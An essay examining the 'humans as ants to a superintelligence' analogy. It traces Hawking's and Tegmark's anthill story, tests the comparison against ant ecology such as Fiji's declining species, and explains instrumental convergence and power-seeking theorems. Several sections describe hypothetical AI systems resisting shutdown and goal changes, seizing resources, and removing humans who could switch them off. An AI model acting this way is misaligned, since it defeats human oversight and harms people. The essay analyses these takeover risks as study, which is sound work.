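# Are humans to a superintelligence as ants are to humans?

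## What the comparison with ants says and where it comes from

People often compare humans with ants to explain how a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could do people great harm without malice. The best-known version comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who gave it in October 2015 in a written question-and-answer session on Reddit. He was responding to a teacher of AI whose classes kept ending in what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher would argue that the press exaggerates the danger, that software has no motives, and that the real trouble is complex code that nobody fully understands and that behaves unpredictably in rare cases. Students would respond by citing reports of Hawking's own warnings. The teacher asked Hawking whether the two views were compatible, and whether it was naive to discount "evil AI".

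Hawking mostly agreed with the teacher. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote in his reply, reprinted in Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs. He gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric green-energy project, who need not hate ants, but if the rising water will flood an anthill, "too bad for the ants". He hoped that humanity would not end up in the ants' position, and he asked the teacher to have students think about how to make AI beneficial as well as how to make it.

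A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word familiar, defined it in much the same way, according to Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*. Nobody has yet publicly shown a system that meets the definition, and the introductory *Superintelligence FAQ* notes that people mostly use the word for hypothetical future AIs. People disagree about how close present systems are. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who is among the sceptics, treats the whole aim as an ideological fixation of the AI companies in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. Bostrom's argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, and he said in his preface that he was not claiming a breakthrough was close.

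A system is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its makers, or humanity, would want it to pursue. It is indifferent, rather than hostile, if it has no preference for or against human welfare. Misalignment is the broader notion, because a system could care about people in a mistaken way and so be misaligned without being indifferent. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, gives the example of a system deciding that everyone would be happiest on hallucinogenic drugs. The person who floods the anthill represents an indifferent system.

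### Who first told the story

Later writers have usually credited the anthill story to Hawking. He repeated it almost word for word in his last writings, which the *Sunday Times* published in 2018, as YHouse's *Symbiotic AI* (2018) shows. But he may not have been the first to tell it, even in the autumn of 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark told the journalist David Pogue the same story, with the same green-energy hydroelectric plant and nearly the same dismissive ending, in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* (Scientific American, October 2015). Tegmark insists there that the person who turns the water on is no "evil ant-killer".

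The dates favour Tegmark slightly. Reddit's moderators collected the questions for Hawking on 27 July 2015, and the archived record of the session, Hawking's *Science AMA Series* (2023), dates his answers to 8 October. By 22 September a blogger had posted a copy of Pogue's companion column, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* (2015), which quotes from his conversation with Tegmark. So Tegmark was telling the story before Hawking's version came out, though not necessarily before Hawking wrote it. The two men were also in contact through the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on the risks of powerful technology, which Tegmark co-founded and Hawking served as a scientific adviser. The wording is so close that one probably took it from the other, or both from somebody else, but the dates do not show which.

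The comparison dates back at least to 1898, when H. G. Wells gave it to an artilleryman in *The War of the Worlds*. The Martians have just destroyed the soldier's army, and he says it was never a war, any more than there is war between men and ants. Ants build their cities and have their revolutions "until the men want them out of the way", and then they go. He then begins to qualify the comparison but breaks off at "Only", and the narrator finishes the thought by pointing out that Martians can eat humans. Wells's version therefore already includes a flaw in the comparison, one that makes the humans' situation worse.

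The comparison with ants entered writing about machines later. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk. It starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that humans would find themselves "the inferior race" beside their machines, and runs to 1993 without mentioning ants. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis (1990) made an early, similar comparison in his essay *The 21st. Century Artilect*. He imagined that artificial intellects facing a shortage of materials might decide to remove the hungriest of the inferior species, and he noted that people have no qualms about killing mosquitoes or cattle. Hawking's short answer makes most of the same argument but leaves out the shortage of materials as a motive.

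Since 2015, writers have varied the building project in the comparison. Eden describes people destroying an anthill to make way for a motorway. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport discusses an interview in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, talking about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes people putting up a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap. The blogger Tim Urban, in his 2015 essay *The AI Revolution*, instead drew a staircase of intelligence with ants, chimpanzees and humans on different steps. He imagined a machine so many steps above humans that it could spend years trying to teach them the smallest part of what it knew, without success. Not everyone who uses the comparison is alarmed. The investor Brad Feld, who credits Urban's essay and calls himself very optimistic about superintelligence, uses the ants simply to describe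 how humans and a superintelligence might relate.

The versions differ on whether the person in charge notices the ants, and this affects the argument. In Hawking's and Tegmark's tellings, the person knows about the anthill and floods it anyway. In Undark's retelling, the engineers "don't care or even notice", and Newport takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machines would not consider humans at all. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, a news report on the Reddit session, describes computers killing people "by accident". Being told about the ants might stop somebody who had not noticed them, but not somebody who already knew and did not care. The versions in which nobody notices are also less believable, because a system better than humans at practically every intellectual task would hardly overlook several billion of them.

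### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy starts from a case that people know and carries one of its features over to a case that they do not. Written out, it has this shape:

1. The known case has features A, B and C, and it also has feature X.
2. The new case has features A, B and C.
3. So the new case probably has feature X too.

Hawking's story compares a superintelligence and humanity to a dam builder and an anthill. In the story, the stronger party in each pair is far more able than the weaker one, has a project that needs the ground the weaker one lives on, and has goals that leave out the weaker one's welfare. The ants lose their homes or their lives, and the analogy is meant to show that humans would too.

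The argument depends on the shared features being what causes X. A single difference that also plays a part in causing X can defeat the argument, however many similarities remain. Philosophers call such a difference a disanalogy. Other differences, such as ants having six legs, don't weaken the argument.

Suppose the valley holds a village instead of an anthill, and the engineer building the dam again has no ill will. People displaced by dams have often fared badly, but engineers do not usually flood a valley with people still in it. It is less clear which difference between people and ants protects the villagers. Perhaps the engineer cares about people and not about ants. Perhaps the villagers can vote, sue and block the road, or it may be enough that they can be asked to leave and will understand the request. The answer matters for the human case because a superintelligence that did not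 care about people would remove the first protection but might leave the others in place.

Critics have called this style of reasoning a false analogy. Shermer (2017) objects that doomsday scenarios treat artificial intelligence as if it were natural intelligence, and cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that they project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This is a fair objection to stories of robot uprisings, but it mostly doesn't apply to the anthill example, because the dam builder has no wish to dominate anything.

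A narrower form of the objection does apply to the ant comparison, and a biologist raised it with Hawking in the same Reddit session. Living things compete for resources because natural selection made them that way, and the biologist asked why a machine that nobody bred to compete would do the same. Hawking conceded that an AI could in principle have any goals. He then relied on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that nearly any goal gives a system reason to survive and gather resources, a thesis now known as instrumental convergence. The engineer in the story has a dam to build, so the ant comparison needs some such argument for expecting an AI to want land or energy.

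Reasoning from ants can still be useful, despite its weaknesses. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out that a superintelligence would probably have options no human could have imagined, and that no human can give an example of one. He instead asks how ants might have tried to align humans with their interests if they had once had the chance. Used this way, the comparison helps people imagine a large difference in intelligence, but it doesn't tell them what options a superintelligence would have.

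### Three claims that share one story

Writers use the anthill comparison to support three claims: that harm needs no malice, that humans would be powerless, and that humans would suffer the ants' fate. They often move from one claim to another without saying so. Hawking was answering a question about malice, but he ended by urging people not to put humanity in the ants' position. The Independent's headline was that AI could wipe out humanity "as humans will be like ants".

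The anthill example comes close to proving that harm doesn't require malice, since one example is enough to show that something can happen, and people do destroy anthills they have nothing against. Eden, who concludes that the risks of AI "arise from indifference, not malevolence", adds two more examples. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, and hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to. Neither animal was in the way, but people wanted something from their bodies. People can therefore harm animals through indifference when they use them as well as when they clear them away.

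Eden goes further and suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the stronger side may be. His own examples don't fit this well, because pigs are far cleverer than ants, yet people arguably treat pigs worse.

The claim about power rests on the size of the gap, and Urban's staircase supports it better than Hawking's dam, though Hawking did say elsewhere in the session that machines might one day exceed human intelligence by more than humans exceed snails. Feld's ants live among giant forces that they can neither picture nor talk to. But greater intelligence doesn't by itself bring greater power. A tenant may be much cleverer than the landlord and still have to pay the rent, because the landlord owns the flat. To show that a far more intelligent system could do as it liked with us, someone would also have to show that humans would have nothing it needed and no way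 to threaten it.

The fate of ants varies more than the story suggests, so anyone who predicts that humans will share it has to specify which fate they mean. Feld lists the ant farm, the anthill under a bicycle wheel, the exterminator called to the kitchen, and the colony left in peace on forty acres of land.

The comparison's claims about malice, power and outcome can hold separately. Suppose a factory lets waste into a river because treating it would cost money. The owners bear no grudge against the town downstream, but people there fall ill. The townspeople sue, win, and go on living where they lived before. They were harmed without malice, but they were not powerless and did not end up like the ants under the reservoir. People can also be powerless and unharmed, as most infants are in their parents' care. So a critic who shows that humans would have some hold over a superintelligence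 has not answered Hawking's point about malice, and that point alone gives no reason to expect extinction.

### What it is about ants

Whether the claims about power and fate also hold for humans and a superintelligence depends on why people can flood an anthill and think no more about it. Seven features of the ants' situation look relevant.

| Feature | Ants and people | People and a superintelligence |
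|---|---|---|
| Overlap in needs | Ants live on ground that people sometimes want | Would it want the land, energy and materials that people live on? |
| Cost of being spared | Saving an anthill is cheap, but often dearer than anyone will pay | How much of its goal would it give up by leaving people alone? |
| Usefulness | Ants do things that help people, but never on request | Could people do anything for it that it could not do more cheaply itself? |
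| Communication | No ant can make an offer or understand one | People can state terms; would it have a reason to listen? |
| Who made whom | Ants had no hand in making people | People build the system and can study it |
| Ability to threaten | Ants can bite, but they cannot stop a dam | Could people switch it off, or build a rival to it? |
| Control of scarce resources | Ants own nothing that a dam builder has to ask for | People run the chip factories, power stations and data networks |

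People are better placed than ants on several of these rows, and some writers have based a reply on just one. Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, argued that people fail to trade with ants largely because the two cannot talk. But counting the differences would be a mistake, because a difference need not favour humans. People who drain a marsh are not trying to prevent an attack by its ants. Humans can switch machines off, and Undark's account of Bostrom's argument gives that ability as a reason for a machine to get rid of them. Being able to threaten a superintelligence might make it listen to humans, or it might lead it to remove them when it would have left harmless creatures in the same position alone.

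## What people have actually done to ants

Both sides appeal to how ants have fared. Optimists point out that people became vastly more powerful than ants and still haven't killed them all. Some call the ants' survival almost guaranteed, since a colony needs only a scrap of forest, meadow or garden, and people leave plenty of those. Pessimists point to the flooded anthill. Biologists know enough about ants to check these claims, and the optimists are right about ants as a whole but wrong about many kinds of ant.

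### How many ants there are

Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough count in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimating that about 20 quadrillion ants (20 × 10¹⁵) are alive at any one time. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, put that at 2.5 million ants for every living person. Earlier writers mostly took a rough figure for all the world's insects and assumed that 1% or 10% of them were ants. The first published number appeared in a 1983 children's book, with no explanation of how it was calculated.

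Schultheiss and colleagues worked upwards from ants that researchers had actually collected, in 489 studies:

1. In a leaf-litter sample, a researcher gathers the dead leaves from a measured patch of ground and extracts the ants. The team averaged these counts to get the number of ants per square metre in each biome, meaning a broad type of habitat such as tropical savanna.
2. They multiplied each average by the biome's total area and added up the results, which gave about 3 quadrillion ants on the ground.
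3. They added the ants that live in trees, using 24 studies in which researchers blew insecticide into the canopy and collected whatever fell.
4. They assumed that only 22% of a colony's ants go out to look for food, so they multiplied the total by 100/22 to include the ones that stay in the nest.

The last step multiplies the count by about four and a half, so the answer depends heavily on that 22%. To estimate the ants' total weight, the team used an average of 0.62 milligrams of carbon per ant. That gives about 12 million tonnes of carbon for all ants, more than for all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as for all humans.

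The team's margin of 5 quadrillion either way covers only the variation between samples, not errors in the assumptions. The count also leaves out boreal forests, ants that forage underground, and all eggs and larvae. Fayle and Klimes expect better data to raise the estimate. In one rainforest, researchers who blew insecticide through every layer of the canopy found 806 ants per square metre. An earlier count at the same place, made by spraying from the ground, was 40. Fayle and Klimes also note that the estimate could be too high, because people have altered more than half of the world's ice-free land. If ant researchers prefer to work in the less damaged places, their averages will be too high for the rest.

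A later paper, *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023), gives a higher estimate of 50 quadrillion ants, with a range from 10 to 90 quadrillion, not counting ants in trees. Its figure for the ants' total weight is close to the earlier one when both are in the same units.

By any of these figures, ants as a group are not close to dying out. But a single count can't show whether there used to be more, and nobody counted the world's ants before people started farming. There are some signs of how people affect ant numbers locally. Schultheiss and colleagues found that traps in city parks and other urban green spaces catch about a sixth as many ants as traps in savannas, though climate may explain some of that gap.

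A total also doesn't show what happens to each kind of ant, and biologists have named more than 15,700 species and subspecies. The total could stay the same even if a few species replaced many others. Similarly, if a supermarket replaced every independent shop in a town, the number of people working in shops might not change, but the shopkeepers would still have lost their businesses.

### What happened to the ants of Fiji

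In Fiji, researchers have studied the species separately. Nobody had tracked the islands' ants over the centuries, so Liu, Sarnat and colleagues (2025) worked out their history from DNA in *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*. They used museum specimens. DNA breaks up as specimens age, so they needed special methods to compare small fragments, according to *Island ant communities show signs of ‘insect apocalypse’*, a news release from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. They sequenced more than 4,100 ants from 144 species.

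Researchers can estimate whether an ant species' numbers rose or fell in the past, and roughly when, by comparing the DNA of many ants of that species. Mutations keep adding genetic variants, and some variants disappear by chance because many ants die without passing theirs on. This loss is faster when there are fewer ants, so a species loses rare variants as its population shrinks and builds up new ones as it grows.

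Liu and colleagues found that 79% of Fiji's endemic ant species, which live nowhere else, were in decline. Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026) puts the number of endemic species at 88, so roughly 70 were declining. The decline began after people first reached the islands about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the last 300 years, when Europeans arrived and brought industrial farming and global trade. Most endemic species live in undisturbed forest high in the mountains, according to Beckwith's *Revealed*, a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Ants that live all over the Pacific, and ants that people brought to Fiji more recently, generally became more common, especially in the disturbed lowlands.

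The researchers can't say exactly what caused the decline. The best predictor of whether an endemic species shrank was how poorly it tolerates habitat disturbance, and the few that held steady tend to be those that can live on farmland or in towns. The University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline* reports that Evan Economo, one of the senior researchers, thinks newly arrived ants are probably pushing out the old ones too. If he is right, people caused part of the decline by carrying other ants across the sea.

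The study doesn't show that any of Fiji's ants have died out, and a species in decline may still survive for a very long time. But the study could also have missed extinctions, because a species that disappeared before anybody collected it would have left no specimen to sequence. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Fiji's Ants Are Struggling*, small islands also tend to suffer from human activity sooner than continents do, and the researchers will need to look elsewhere before they can say whether ants are declining more widely.

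Still, Fiji is a better test of the ant comparison than the anthill and the dam, because it actually happened. Most of the people who settled the islands had probably never seen the mountain ants, let alone wished them harm. They were growing food and moving goods, and most of the native ant species dwindled over the centuries.

### When people try to kill them all

People have sometimes tried to kill every ant of one species in one place. Michigan Public (2022) reported the eradication of the invasive yellow crazy ant from a remote American atoll in the Pacific. An atoll is well suited to this because it is small enough to search and new ants can't walk in from elsewhere.

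In the late 1950s the US Department of Agriculture began dropping insecticide from aircraft to get rid of the red imported fire ant in the southern states. The insecticide killed many fire ants, but it also killed native ants that competed with them. Fire ants then moved back into the empty ground, and today they occupy far more of the South than they did when the campaign started.

People failed to exterminate the fire ant, which they hated, while the settlers of Fiji caused the decline of dozens of ant species they had no interest in. The fire ant breeds fast, hides underground and does well on disturbed land, which helped it survive, whereas Fiji's mountain ants coped badly with disturbance.

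The fire ants' survival is only weak evidence that humans would survive a superintelligence that wanted them gone. Humans are large, easy to find and slow to reproduce, and there are only about eight billion of them. The Department of Agriculture also had to work with 1950s insecticides and a limited budget, and a superintelligence would presumably make a better plan. The fire ants do show that being more intelligent than something and wanting to destroy it are sometimes not enough to destroy it.

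### The group, the species and the colony

Whether ants have done badly depends on whether one counts the whole group, species or colonies. Ants as a group are thriving, though many of Fiji's species are not. People also destroy individual colonies all the time, with ploughs, foundations and boiling water, usually without affecting the species.

The survival of ants as a group is more comparable to the survival of mammals than to the survival of humans, who are a single species. Few people would be reassured that mammals will probably survive superintelligence, because humans could still die out.

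It is harder to say which ants humans most resemble. In some ways humans are like the ants that spread in Fiji, since they live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and cope well with disturbed land. But those ants spread where people had made more land that suited them. Humans would do well in the same way only if a superintelligence made more of the world suit them, and an indifferent one would do that only by accident. If it changed the world in other ways, humans could be like the mountain ants, well adapted to conditions that were disappearing.

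The survival of the species is also a low standard. If a disaster killed nine people in ten, about 800 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 1750. Humanity would be in no immediate danger of extinction, but the disaster would be the worst thing that had ever happened to it. Hardly anybody thinks about ants this way, because few people care what happens to a particular ant. People do care about particular people, so when the comparison is applied to humans, the destruction of a colony matters as much as the survival of the species.

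If humans shared the fate of ants, they might survive in large numbers but occasionally lose a town to a project they didn't understand. They might instead dwindle over centuries, or disappear. The first two outcomes have happened to ants, and the third may well have too, but the Fiji study can't provide examples of it.

### The argument from coexistence

Some optimists argue more broadly that when two kinds of creature have conflicting goals, they usually settle into a relationship that both can survive. Sometimes both sides benefit. People could wipe out bees, but they need bees to pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, and zoologists think the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents. In other cases the two sides avoid each other. A swimmer who sees a jellyfish goes somewhere else, because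 that is much easier than exterminating jellyfish. Most often the stronger side ignores the weaker, as people ignore plankton.

The optimists conclude that a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them too. They don't think its greater ability makes a disaster more likely. A more capable system could destroy humans more easily, but it could also avoid them or work with them more easily, so its ability alone doesn't determine which it would choose.

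The optimists are right that the stronger side doesn't always destroy the weaker. People ignore most ants most of the time, and there are still quadrillions of ants. But being ignored is less safe than the optimists suggest. The settlers of Fiji mostly ignored its mountain ants, and about four in five of the endemic species declined anyway. The optimists accept that indifference can be destructive, and mention rainforest plants and animals, but they think such cases make up a small share of relationships between species.

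That share depends on which relationships one includes. The optimists include a huge number of species that people hardly ever meet, such as most of the life in the oceans. These cases are weak evidence about what happens when the stronger side wants the land the weaker side lives on. Including them is like estimating the danger of living beside a volcano by averaging over everyone on Earth. People also easily forget the species that fared worst, because those species are extinct.

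The decline of Fiji's ants also casts some doubt on the claim about ability, because it sped up over the same 300 years in which people there gained industrial farming and worldwide trade. The timing doesn't prove cause, and greater ability can also help wildlife, since rich countries can afford nature reserves. But people set up nature reserves largely because some of them care about nature, and an indifferent superintelligence would lack that reason to use its ability kindly.

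The optimists also have an unusual idea of what counts as a catastrophe. They accept that people kill vast numbers of mosquitoes but say this is nowhere near catastrophic for mosquitoes as a class. By that standard, the disaster that left 800 million people alive might not be a catastrophe either.

### What ants need and what people need

Even if a superintelligence treated people as people treat ants, people might fare worse than ants do. Ants need breathable air, water and moderate temperatures, as we do, so when people keep the planet fit for themselves, they keep it fit for most ants too. A machine doesn't need breathable air or clean water, so it could let the oxygen run down or the rain turn toxic without harming itself. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze.

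People also depend on machinery and on one another. An ant colony can live off a garden, but a city needs fuel, fertiliser and lorries. If a superintelligence took the oil fields and left people only firewood, most of them would starve even if it never attacked anybody.

Critics of the optimists say that humans need a narrower range of conditions than ants do, which is only partly true. With clothes, fire and tools, people live in the Arctic, while ants are missing from the polar regions, as Fayle and Klimes note. Small groups of people might survive changes that would destroy every city, but the present population of eight billion needs more particular conditions. Losing the oil fields would therefore be a reason to expect most people to die, but only something like a change in the air or the temperature would threaten everybody.

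The optimists reply that a system so far beyond humans might want things people have no use for, and that leaving things as they are is often easier than replacing them. They could turn out to be right, but a superintelligence could do people great harm by taking only one of the many things they need at once, such as farmland, fuel or a stable climate. Most of Fiji's mountain ants declined even though they had breathable air and the right temperature throughout, apparently because they also needed undisturbed forest.

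## An anthill in the way of a dam: why almost any goal calls for resources

Hawking's dam builder, like the settlers of Fiji, harms ants because he wants something else. The argument behind the comparison is easier to check with its steps written out:

1. The system has a goal and acts to achieve it.
2. More land, energy, matter or computing power would help it achieve that goal.
3. Humans live on those resources or use them.
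4. Nothing in the goal gives the system a reason to leave humans what they need.
5. So the system will take the resources, and humans will lose them.

The argument worries people because it doesn't depend on a particular goal. If it applied only to systems whose goal was conquest, developers could avoid building them. Nobody disputes that humans use land and energy, but people disagree about whether more resources would help with nearly every goal, and whether a system trained by people would end up with a goal that gave no weight to humans.

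The argument also has a gap, because something can be useful without being worth taking. Seawater contains gold, but people leave it there because extracting it costs more than it would sell for. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that the resources are worth what it takes to get them. Hawking could leave that premise out because ants can't make a dam much more expensive.

### Many goals, the same means

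In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to keep itself running, to stop anyone changing its goal, and to gather resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain this with Bostrom's example of a system that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If somebody destroyed the system, there would be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to avoid being destroyed even if it has no fear of death. It has the same reason to stop anyone reprogramming it to make staples. It also has a reason to gather steel and electricity, because with more of them it could make more paperclips.

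Omohundro claims that the system would work out these steps for itself, as a person saving for a house works out that a better-paid job would help. His word "drive" can mislead, because it suggests something like hunger that a designer would have to build in.

Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. He listed five:

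- self-preservation, because a system that has stopped running can't do much for its goal
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present goals, because a later version with other goals would work on those instead
- cognitive enhancement, because a better reasoner makes better plans
- technological perfection, because better tools get more out of the same materials
- resource acquisition

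Only the last of these directly explains why an anthill might end up under water, but pursuing the others often requires it too. A system would need more chips and electricity to think faster, and it might guard against accidents by keeping spare copies of itself, which need computers to run on.

Bostrom claimed that this holds for a wide range of goals, though there are exceptions. A system that only had to add two numbers and stop would have no use for a power station. But it can be hard to tell from a task's wording how many resources it needs. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The task ends once the system finds a proof, but nobody knows how much computing that would take, and Minsky suggested that the system might use up the Earth to build computers for the search.

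Two parties can compete for resources even when their goals look compatible. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they have a reason to fight over the energy.

Some critics reply that a superintelligence would be too unpredictable for anyone to say what it would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing chess against a much stronger program. The human player can't predict the program's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can predict anything, but the chess player knows the program is trying to win, while people might not know what a superintelligence was trying to do. Instrumental convergence is an attempt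 to make predictions anyway, from whatever most goals have in common.

### A region the system does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to test the argument mathematically, partly because some writers expected a superintelligence to ignore humans and use the plentiful resources elsewhere. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions need resources that the agent must already have, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. At the end, the agent gives each region a score that depends on the state it is in, and adds up the scores:

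U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is the score the agent gives it. The agent picks the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. If it is indifferent to the region where humans live, it scores a forest, a city and bare rock there equally.

The main theorem concerns plans that yield more resources than they use, such as building solar panels that give back more energy than they took to make. Suppose the agent could carry out such a plan in the humans' region and use the gains to score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every one of its best plans takes resources from the humans' region. A plan that left the region alone would score the same there, because every state of the region scores the same, but it would score lower elsewhere, so its total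 would be lower.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. But their model supplies the missing premise that an agent indifferent to a region strips it of resources whenever it would gain more resources than it uses in doing so.

Suppose the humans' region would yield 10 units of resources, stripping it would use up 3, and each unit is worth one point to the agent elsewhere. The agent gains 7 points, so it takes the resources. Now suppose the people there can sabotage machines and cut power lines, so that stripping the region would use up 9 more units. The agent would use 12 units to get 10, so it leaves the region alone. It cares no more about the people than before. They are safe because they have leverage, which the ants didn't have.

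This protection depends on how much the agent expects to spend dealing with resistance. If it found a way to reduce that added amount from 9 to 6, it would spend 9 in total to get 10, and so would take the resources. People would also defend some places more fiercely than others, so an agent that found the cities too much trouble might still take the farmland around them. Resistance could also make the people themselves a target, if the agent would spend less on removing them than on putting up with them.

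The agent might also care about the region a little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that slight concern isn't enough when the agent has more to gain elsewhere. In the example, an agent that would lose at most 2 points by ruining the humans' region still strips it when nobody resists, because it gains 7. It would hold back if ruining the region cost it 8. In a simplified form, the agent takes the resources when

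y − c − r > v

where y is the yield, c is the ordinary cost of taking it, r is the cost of resistance, and v is the value the agent would lose by ruining the region. People can therefore be safe because the yield is low, because taking it is expensive, or because the system cares about them. Hawking's ants had almost no protection of any kind.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can permanently burn a bit to get one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1. It scores a point for each 1 in the regions it cares about. Suppose humans live in a region of four bits, and the agent cares only about another region of four bits, all of them 0. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all the humans' bits, it can flip all four of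 its own and score 4, so it burns the humans' entire region.

The humans would not necessarily be safe even if the agent cared about their region. In the toy universe, caring about a region means wanting it full of 1s, so the agent would flip or burn nearly every bit that wasn't already a 1. People who had arranged their bits in some other way would lose that arrangement. An agent can care what happens to a place without caring what its inhabitants want, as with Eden's imagined system that puts everyone on hallucinogenic drugs.

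The model is much simpler than the world, and some of its assumptions make the agent more dangerous. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real system could do. Its goal also depends only on how things end up, so a plan that takes a thousand years to work is as good as a quick one. An impatient system might not take some of the resources that this agent would.

The main theorem also guarantees only that the agent takes some resources. A walker who picks blackberries takes resources from a wood without doing it much harm. In the toy universe, the agent takes everything because every extra unit of energy is useful and it loses nothing by burning a bit. The theorem doesn't settle whether a real system would stop after taking a little, which depends on how soon more resources would stop being useful to it.

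### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with an agent that has a particular goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many different goals would lead an agent to make the same choice. They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe a series of choices. Each process has a set of states, actions that move the agent from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other rule collects more reward.

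Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left branch leads to one end state and the right branch lets it choose among three. It stays forever in the end state it reaches, so only the reward there matters in the long run. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best one is therefore on the left with probability 1/4 and on the right with probability 3/4. The right branch is more likely to contain the best end state because it has more of them, even though they are no better on average than the one on the left.

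The rewards don't have to be random. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 different orders. The 4 is on the left in six of them and on the right in the other 18, so going right is best in three-quarters of them. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then for any reward function, at least half of the ways of rearranging its rewards make the larger set at least as good a choice. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour the larger set.

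The theorem bears on AI risk because being shut down is like taking the left branch. A system that is permanently switched off has only one outcome left, while a running system usually has many, so the optimal policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later raised the guarantee from one-half to three-quarters for a small example from the original paper. They suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

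Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by how well an agent could do on average if its goal were uncertain:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over possible reward functions. γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 for an agent with one end state available and 3/4 for an agent that can choose among three.

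More power in this sense isn't always worth having. Suppose a long road leads to three towns, and a short road leads to only two of them. The long road leaves more options open, but a traveller who already knows which town is best should take it only if the short road doesn't go there. If the rewards are random, that happens one time in three. Turner and colleagues include a similar case to show that their result isn't true by definition.

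### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about shutdown and keeping options open, so it doesn't directly explain why anybody would flood an anthill. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They also wrote that they didn't yet understand when gaining power in their sense takes power away from others. An agent could keep its options open by learning a language, which takes nothing from anyone else.

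Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. Their theorem applies to optimal policies in small worlds that the agent can see completely, while real systems see only part of the world and rarely act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli partly addressed these limits in a follow-up, showing that a tendency to seek power doesn't require optimal decisions, as long as changing the decision-maker's goal readily changes what it does. A system that settles for a good enough result can meet this condition.

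The theorem's implications for trained systems are less clear. It assumes that the system is trying to get reward, but in training, reward is a signal that developers use to adjust the system, and this might not produce a system that wants reward. A child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may come to love music, come to love praise, or just get into the habit of practising, and we can't tell which from the praise alone.

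Turner now thinks this problem is serious. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post about the theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but he called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave such an unrealistic picture of what reward does. He had a higher opinion of the follow-up with Tadepalli, which treats reward more realistically. In his 2022 doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, he had put the chance that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, unless the field changed course. By September 2024 he was much less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment and more concerned about people misusing AI.

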